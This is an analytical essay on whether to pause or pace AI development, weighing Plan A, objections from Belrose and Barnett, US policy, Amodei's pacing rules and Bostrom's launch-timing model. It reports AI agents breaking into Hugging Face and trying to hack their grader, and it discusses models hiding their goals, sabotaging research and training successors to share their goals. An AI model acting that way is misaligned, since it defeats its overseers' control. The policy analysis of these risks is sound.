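Plan A gives up the US lead on purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explained its four principles in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). One is to spread AI widely enough that other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The other principles are to buy time, to publish nearly all AI research, and to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centers built under it so the race would not restart with ten or a hundred times the computing power.

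Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months would be too short. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face break-in because somebody noticed it. A smarter misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, leaving its developers no failure to learn from. He suspects that even a decade would be too short for human researchers working without AI, so Plan A relies on AI to do most of the work.

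Alexander says the plan does not wait longer because treaties break down (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years) and computing power hidden from inspectors becomes more dangerous over time. The scenario also describes a much longer shutdown, Plan S, which the AI Futures Project has acknowledged "might even be better than Plan A."

The project estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Under current conditions, he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on humanity. Together, his two estimates imply that the plan removes roughly 70 percent of the risk or more. The main example above assumed a 30 percent reduction, but Plan A also involves a decade of work and an enormous AI workforce.

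### What they say about stopping alone

In March 2026, Alexander made fun of the debate in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement with China, and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, until the supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" The dialogue quotes Yudkowsky's book, which says that the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind." It also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

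Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause. Even a joint US-Chinese pause would probably last only a couple of years before another country's developers reached the frontier, unless the two governments enforced it globally.

PauseAI said in its 2024 proposal that individual countries "can and should" pause now, the United States above all, but that nobody can expect them to hold out for long if others continue. In its *Theory of Change*, though, PauseAI expects no single country to pause. It names two routes to an international pause: a treaty, or a unilateral halt in the highly centralized chip supply chain, which would affect developers everywhere.

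Kokotajlo comes closest to recommending that one country act first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, China would take longer to catch up than the length of the current American lead, and the United States would give up less by moving first than it seems.

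### If the pause fails

The LessWrong calculation assumes that a pause works. It omits the case where a pause collapses in 2035 and leaves someone else in the lead.

A treaty may never come about. David Gould of PauseAI Australia originally gave a pause treaty about a 15 percent chance and has since raised his estimate, though still to "nowhere near 50%." Long odds barely weaken the case for a mutual pause, because if the United States and China never sign, neither will have stopped or lost ground. They matter much more to a country that stops first and hopes the other will follow.

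A treaty that countries sign and then break is more dangerous. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a pause advocate recounts a conversation with antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, who doubts that any limit on training could last more than three or four years before someone defected. Antra argues that AI is useful even in secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction has little use unless others know about it. The advocate became warier of pausing but still thought Plan A was a reasonable starting point. Antra's figure is a guess made in a chat, but the argument in the LessWrong post depends on a pause lasting more than seventy years.

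Suppose a broken pause leaves a less careful developer ahead, so that superintelligence has only a 40 percent chance of going well, compared with 50 percent without a pause. If the pause holds with probability s, waiting is worth 0.693s + 0.4(1 − s), where 0.693 is the post's 70 percent chance of success after a pause, reduced by its 1 percent loss from delay. Waiting is better than not pausing only if s is above about 34 percent. If a broken pause cuts the chance to 30 percent, s must be above about 51 percent. The post's claim that no reasonable numbers reverse its conclusion is therefore wrong.

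The objection is weaker against someone as pessimistic as MIRI. Suppose racing has a 5 percent chance of going well, a lasting pause has 25 percent, and a broken pause has none. A lasting pause still gains the same 20 points, but it now needs only about a 20 percent chance of holding to be the better choice, because racing would almost certainly end in catastrophe anyway.

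## The case that a pause hands the lead to worse actors

Many opponents of a pause think any pause governments adopt would cover only some countries. Such a pause would stop the developers who take safety seriously and help those who don't.

### A pause that binds only the careful

The AI researcher Nora Belrose first set out this view in full in 2023, in an essay for an online debate about pausing AI. She writes that an ideal pause would cover every country that might build powerful AI. She thinks this is unachievable because any government could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign an agreement, or by signing it and continuing in secret. She also expects some governments to doubt that alignment is as hard as pessimists believe. The worldwide ban on chemical weapons does not reassure her, because AGI would be far more useful, in war and in everything else.

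So suppose the United States and some of its allies pause and other countries do not. Belrose expects much of the work to move elsewhere:

- Illegal labs in the pausing countries rent computing power abroad.
- The researchers who care least about safety go to work for foreign labs, often without leaving home.
- Governments outside the pause see their chance and invest heavily in AI.
- Law-abiding labs exploit loopholes, for example by building models with fewer parameters than the legal limit that use them more efficiently.

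Safety researchers might need official approval for experiments that could also advance capabilities, which would slow their work much as drug regulation slows medical research.

Belrose also expects the pause to end badly. As other countries catch up, pressure to lift the pause would grow, and the decision would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. If a government then lifted the pause in a hurry, it would release the whole compute overhang at once. She concedes that some of these predictions are probably wrong.

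The essay also depends on optimism about alignment. Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, so she thinks it would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people. She considered GPT-4 fairly well aligned already, and she expected safety research to stagnate if researchers had nothing stronger to study. In the sum above, her m and r are both low, and r might even be negative.

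Events since then have weakened the argument for a low m. OpenAI had full access to the numbers inside the models that broke into Hugging Face, so such access is evidently not enough to control what a model does. But Belrose's predictions about where AI work would go do not depend on her optimism, so someone who worries much more about misalignment could accept them.

### A short pause that becomes a long one

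In the same debate, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end. He saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

Governments have lifted some moratoriums quickly, but others have lasted. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban in 1963. Building nuclear power plants remained legal in the United States, but regulators could keep adding requirements, and capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

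Barnett expects an AI pause to be hard to lift because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. Many people fear that a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof that a model was not hiding them, six months would not be enough time to produce it, and Barnett doubts that even decades would be enough. Fear of the compute overhang would give governments another reason to extend the pause.

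Some supporters of a pause, including MIRI, accept that it may last decades and see the lack of any proof of safety as a reason to wait. One reader of Barnett's essay replied that a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe. Another suggested that regulators could approve particular systems as they became safe, without waiting to decide whether AI in general is safe.

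Barnett's warning therefore matters most to people who want a six-month pause but would regret a ten-year one. He was undecided about a pause that really would be brief.

### Enforcement and tyranny

A worldwide pause would keep work from moving abroad, but someone would have to enforce it. Barnett compares the task to abolishing tax havens. Most governments would like to be rid of them, but they survive because any country can attract capital by cutting its taxes. A country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more than a tax haven does.

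Enforcement would also get harder over time. Barnett estimates that training human-level AI may eventually take only about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit in their proposed agreement at the same number. If a ban on making AI chips raised the price of computing by 1,000 percent, to 11 times its old level, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase. The price has historically halved every two to three years, so this would take seven to ten years.

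Better algorithms would shorten that time. Barnett cites an estimate from computer vision that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every nine months. If that rate held for advanced AI, the two trends together would cancel the increase in about two years.

The authorities would therefore also have to stop algorithmic progress, much of which comes from small experiments and published papers. Barnett thinks this would take worldwide surveillance and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily consider free speech. It might also take wars against countries that refused to join. The damage could outlast the pause, as the effects of communist rule on East German political culture outlasted the state itself.

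Belrose later added this objection to her own. She thinks a global pause is unlikely. Even if countries achieved one, she thinks it would do net harm because enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

Barnett does not think a global police state would be worse than an AI catastrophe. He would accept one if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that. His argument therefore depends on m, and the earlier sum can show how much. Take a mutual pause with r = 0.3 and an overhang of 0.01, and let t be the chance that enforcing it leads to a lasting tyranny worth 0. The pause is then worth (1 − t)X, compared with 1 − m for carrying on, so it helps only if

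t < 1 − (1 − m) / X

The limit on t is about 0.5 percent when m is 5 percent, 6 percent when m is 20 percent, and 30 percent when m is 60 percent. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely can reject a worldwide pause over even a small risk of tyranny.

One reader replied that the added risk would be slight, because people and states would almost certainly rather give up the pause than live under totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of humanity already lives in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. Those facts show that people often live under such governments, but not that rival countries would submit to a single one to keep a ban on AI.

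If breaking the ban would be as profitable as Barnett believes, the ban seems more likely to collapse than to produce a world government. A collapse could be dangerous too, because whoever had cheated most would be ahead.

### Washington's argument in 2026

When US officials rejected a moratorium in September 2026, they mainly cited competition with China. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen." Later that month he compared the warnings to "hoaxes" and said they were meant to stop American progress when "we're leading China by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

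A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Reuters reported that House Speaker Johnson rejected both a moratorium and a transnational agency to regulate AI.

The commentator Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (ones anyone may download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. He thinks Amodei's proposals threaten both. He writes that China already leads in open-weight models and that users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have copies. This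 part of Leavy's argument is about release conditions, and a country could pause training without adopting them.

Trump's remarks contain two estimates that move the sum in opposite directions. If the feared events "won't happen," m is close to zero and a pause is a bad idea even without a rival. At m = 1 percent, a pause that removes 30 percent of the risk lowers it by 0.3 points, less than the 1 point that the overhang adds. But if the United States leads "by a lot," it is less likely to lose that lead during a short pause, so q is low. The argument from China is stronger for someone who thinks the lead is small. Qi reported that the Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in 2026.

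Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies also dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. A company might well want rules that hold back its competitors. But people who know the technology well also have doubts about safety. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that OpenAI's chief scientist had said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

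Johnson opposes a moratorium but says companies are free to slow down. If all the leading US companies slowed down, however, the country could lose as much of its lead as under a moratorium of the same length. The main difference is that the companies could speed up again without waiting for Congress.

### A careless rival and a bad ruler

Opponents of a pause often claim both that Chinese developers would be less careful (a higher n in the sum) and that Chinese dominance would be bad even if the AI stayed under control (a higher a).

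The table shows the break-even q for different rivals when m is 20 percent. As before, the pause removes 30 percent of the risk and the overhang adds 1 point.

| The rival | n | a | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| As careful as the leader, and no worse as a ruler | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| Less careful, but no worse as a ruler | 30% | 0 | 33% |
| As careful, but a worse ruler | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Less careful and a worse ruler | 30% | 0.5 | 10% |
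| A ruler as bad as a catastrophe | any | 1 | 6% |

With these numbers, the case depends mostly on the fear of Chinese rule. For someone who already has that fear, adding that China is less careful moves the break-even only from 11 to 10 percent. The claim that China is less careful also assumes that misalignment is a serious danger, so it gives little support to someone who thinks misalignment is a hoax.

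Bessent's statement that nothing else would matter, if taken literally, corresponds to the bottom row. Even in that row, a pause that adds 3 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead is worthwhile. To reject every pause, someone with Bessent's view of China must also assume that m is low, that r is low, or that even a short pause would put the lead at serious risk. At m = 5 percent, for example, the break-even in the bottom row falls to about 0.5 percent.

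China's government may not be less cautious than the US government. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

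However, Xi's words are weak evidence of what Chinese labs do, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the one ahead to be careful. They also don't show how China would use AI that it did control.

### Chips, copying and stopping together

Supporters of slower development have three main replies. The first is to restrict China's access to chips. Amodei wants the United States to tighten export controls and crack down on distillation by Chinese labs, Qi reported. If these measures work, the same pause carries a lower q. They would also hinder some of the labs that Belrose expects to appear abroad, because those labs would need many chips. The US government has adopted part of this program without the slowdown. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that it tightened its limits on chip exports just before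 the Shenzhen meeting.

Chip controls may also make China less willing to stop. Chinese experts told Qi that American calls to slow down were an attempt to hold China back. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst. Despite the new limits, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI.

Another reply is that a slower leader also slows its followers, as Kokotajlo argues. Bessent's statement to Congress that Chinese firms distill from closed US models gives this some support (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Belrose also assumed that countries outside a pause would advance somewhat more slowly. But distillation mainly helps a follower approach the leader's level. If Chinese labs can advance from there through their own research, the United States would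 still lose its lead in a long enough pause, though how long that would take is disputed.

The remaining reply is that the leading countries should stop together, so that neither gains on the other. Superville and Tang reported that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, hopes people in China who see the same problems will agree to "mutual slowing."

The Trump administration has shown little interest in such an agreement. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. That month the two governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but a dialogue does not oblige anyone to slow down.

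Belrose's distinction between ideal and realistic pauses affects the value of campaigning for a worldwide pause, because the campaign might persuade only the United States. In the main example with m = 20 percent, a mutual pause gains 0.05. If a pause by the United States alone adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead, its value is −0.10 (0.05 − 0.3 × 0.50). The campaign then does net harm unless it is at least twice as likely to produce the mutual pause as the unilateral one. If the unilateral pause adds only 15 points, its value is −0.025, and the campaign breaks even when the mutual pause is half as likely as the unilateral one.

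## The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

Some people who fear both misalignment and a Chinese victory measure the American lead in months. They think the US can use those months for caution, and can gain more by holding China back, but must not use more than it has. In terms of the sum, they want as much safety work as possible while q, the added chance of losing the lead, stays close to zero. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. Leicht sees more promise in adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but adds that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice.

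The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up because its labs learn so much from American ones.

Take a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Chinese labs then advance at half speed when American labs stand still. Suppose their speed rises steadily with the American speed, v, where 1 is full speed. China moves at 0.5 + 0.5v, and each month the gap shrinks by

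(0.5 + 0.5v) − v = 0.5(1 − v)

months of progress. If the United States stops, the lead is gone after 12 months. At half speed it lasts 24 months, in which American labs make 12 months of progress. Either way, American AI is 12 months behind its original schedule when China draws level. In this simple model the lead buys a fixed amount of delay, and the leader chooses when to use it.

### What changed Amodei's mind

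Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Amodei writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so time spent studying them is more useful.

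Two developments convinced him that companies now need to slow down. One was the start of recursive self-improvement. He thinks it has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026 and could move faster than people can understand and control the results.

The other development was the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that the agents behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months, a timeframe that is a guess, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argues that the damage from the break-in stayed small because the agents lacked capability, and that companies are rapidly making agents more capable.

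Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He does not derive the figure. His plan has three steps:

- Companies let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
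- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. He also thinks people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small."

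His company, Anthropic, had explained the fear of authoritarian AI at greater length in May in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits what they can do. Powerful AI could remove that limit, and it could also shift the military balance within weeks of a new model's completion. In the sum, both are reasons for a high a, the share of value lost if the rival leads and keeps control of its AI.

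The sequel spells out the five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined procedure.

Those rules and the embedded evaluators would make it possible to verify a slowdown, and two more rules would limit how fast companies could advance. Under a "speed limit," a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. The government would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law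 mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

Amodei estimates that the United States is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI business. A slowdown of a year or two could use up all of that lead unless something enlarged it or China slowed too.

Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) interprets Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, which only an international agreement could provide. The project now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate such an agreement. It would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless,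 and then as slowly as it could without losing, which resembles the course Amodei prefers.

### Four rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project published its domestic proposals in the summer of 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. The group proposed four rules, ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out, and thought the government could impose some of them almost immediately.

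The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. They would keep earning money, and inspectors would have an easy rule to check. A company could still stockpile training data beforehand, and its staff could find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

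A second rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. Since much research serves both safety and capabilities, inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for it and share the benefit with every competitor. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their most advanced methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The project suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent and raising it once the system works.

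Larsen and Dean developed this rule further in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would log every computing job, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research and 19 percent on customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent from January 2027 would gain a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

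A company could also wait until at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would delay the day when a model doing this research is capable enough to sabotage it or to train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably also get each new model before the company used it for research. The rule has the most effect if AI is rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect it to cause little delay. Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the same idea.

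The last rule would cap risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company could then move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. Unlike simple limits on computing power, the cap would also give the company a reason to choose a safer but much less efficient design, or to withdraw a model caught trying to corrupt its successor.

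But a risk cap requires the ability to evaluate risk as well as the ability to restrain development, a distinction Carlsmith (2026) draws in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In the summer the AI Futures Project considered this rule ideal if governments could run it well, but by November its blog had published an argument against relying on anything similar for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

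Amodei takes the other side of this dispute. In September he mentioned both computing limits and capability thresholds, but according to Parekh he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds are the better incentive if assessors can tell when safety has caught up, but if they can't, a computing limit, though cruder, at least slows everyone by a known amount.

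### From 75 percent to 40

A worked example from the AI Futures Project illustrates the risk cap. In it, regulation cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The example covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The project converts the 40 percent to an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month for three frontier companies.

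These are judgments. The project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is, and it chose the numbers "for the sake of example."

The monthly figure fits the formula for cumulative hazard if the period stays at 18 months. A 40 percent probability corresponds to H = 0.51, and dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives a little over 0.9 percent. The same calculation gives about 2.6 percent at full speed. But a slowdown would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach H = 0.9, or a 59 percent chance of takeover. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a cap of nearly 0.6 percent a month. The project expects the danger to be lower early and higher later, so a single average leaves out much of what a regulator would have to decide.

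For comparison, the project cites a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, or roughly 14,000 times that limit, for an event that could end humanity. The project accepts a risk this high because the United States might not achieve a lower one by acting alone. The United States could lower the cap if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up.

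### Making the lead longer

A longer lead would allow more caution, so people who hold this position usually want to slow China's AI development as well. Anthropic estimates in its May paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted quickly. That would be enough, or nearly enough, for the year or two Amodei wants.

The main tool is control over chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese labs get around the controls by smuggling chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Labs can also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because US export law covers the sale of a chip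 but not its use from abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill as of May. Amodei backs three other bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Limits on distillation would cut off another source of Chinese progress. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The company wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and to help American labs share information about it. In July, Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

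Neither measure helps much if a rival can steal the model. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a foreign government, so racing to superhuman AI could let China steal it soon afterward. Slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. Parekh reports that Anthropic has used its own models to find many of the more than 18,000 security problems it says it has fixed, and that it keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computers.

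In the simple model from earlier, China's speed is 0.5 from its own research plus up to 0.5 from learning what American labs do. If better security and less distillation cut the second part to 0.3, the United States could move at about 71 percent of full speed forever without losing any of its lead, because China would be moving at 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.71, which is also about 0.71. If chip controls instead cut the first part to 0.4, the matching speed would be 80 percent.

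It is harder to say how well the real measures work. Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to restrict, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite years of export controls. Anthropic blames loopholes in the controls, and it can also cite Chinese executives who say the chip shortage is a main constraint on their progress.

### Racing, containment and unspent months

Some critics think that seeking a bigger lead fuels the race that makes caution difficult. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, because energy, manufacturing and alliances also count. If AI does become powerful enough to override all of those, Bauschard questions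 whether the United States would still control it. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post, adds that authoritarian rule at home does not by itself make a country a threat to others.

Anthropic answers that a close race is less safe than a lopsided one, because it leads companies to rush out products and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It also says the Chinese government already uses AI to hack foreign companies and agencies. As evidence that Chinese labs are less careful, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those results concern misuse more than loss of control, so they support only part of the claim that a Chinese lead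 would raise the risk of a misalignment catastrophe.

China has an obvious reason to see this as containment, and Chinese analysts have said so. Anthropic's paper talks about locking in a lead and helping democracies win. It argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, because it then has something to bargain with. Plan A instead assumes that China will sign because a deal lets it catch up.

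The United States and China have agreed on minimum guardrails and set up a hotline for AI incidents, but neither step requires anyone to slow down. Lifland and Westover both think that visibly slowing down now would show China that the United States is serious. That signal would be hard to combine with the AI Futures Project's fallback if talks fail, Plan B, which Westover describes as sabotaging China to gain more time for safety.

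The leading company may also never use its months of lead to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. The sequel does call for an outside agency that could stop a training run. Until such an agency exists, the pace depends on companies' choices.

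In November, Anthropic chose to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies this by six, a guess at the number of model generations left before humans lose control, and gets 84 days. Häggström compares the offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a large sacrifice.

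Amodei calls these steps experiments and says that six weeks is a lot when American labs are only a few months apart. His reply is partly persuasive, because the lead over China belongs to the country as a whole. A company that waits alone will be passed once it uses up its own, smaller lead over its American rivals, but if the law made all of them wait, they could use the whole national lead. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Scott Alexander had argued against that view in November, in a debate over whether AI companies and their employees should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness."

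A government can also lengthen its country's lead without ever slowing development. In its May paper, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but did not recommend slowing development at home. The US government has so far taken a similar approach. If it does only that, China may fall further behind, but American developers will have no extra time to make their own models safe.

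## The case that delay itself costs lives

The sum above includes a term, d, for the harm caused by delay, which was zero in the main example. It would be above zero for someone with a fatal illness that superintelligence might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argued in February 2026 that anyone who wants to postpone superintelligence should count those deaths.

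The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. In this working paper, he asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will kill the patient if untreated.

### Now or never

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, and the only alternative is never to launch it, launching gives people longer lives on average when

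(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years is based on medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties die at a rate of 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. At a constant 0.07 percent, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. Small errors in these inputs barely change the limit. It is 96 percent with 50 years in place of 40, and between 97 and 98 percent across the whole range of death rates.

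The result depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure aging. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

### The best time to launch

Safety research may make superintelligence less dangerous over time, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose research lowers this risk at a steady rate g. Until the launch, people die at a rate h of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year.

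Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by g × p a year. But some people die in the meantime, at the rate h, and lose the long life they would have had with probability 1 − p. The others gain a year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of a successful launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

g × p + 1/1,400 > h × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which it is best to launch:

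p = (h − 1/1,400) / (h + g)

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, g is 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. The table gives this risk level for several rates of progress, and how long the wait would be from different starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
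|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | 69% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waiting times come from Bostrom's paper, except for the 31 years, which corrects the paper's figure of 14.3. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms it.

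Waits are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when research moves at a moderate speed and people start out very pessimistic. If research is really lowering the risk, a society that repeats the calculation every year will eventually launch, because the level of risk at which it should launch stays the same. One reader had worried that such a society would always decide to wait a few more years.

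Some results depend on how people value the future. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 1 percent progress a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. For someone who values each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again.

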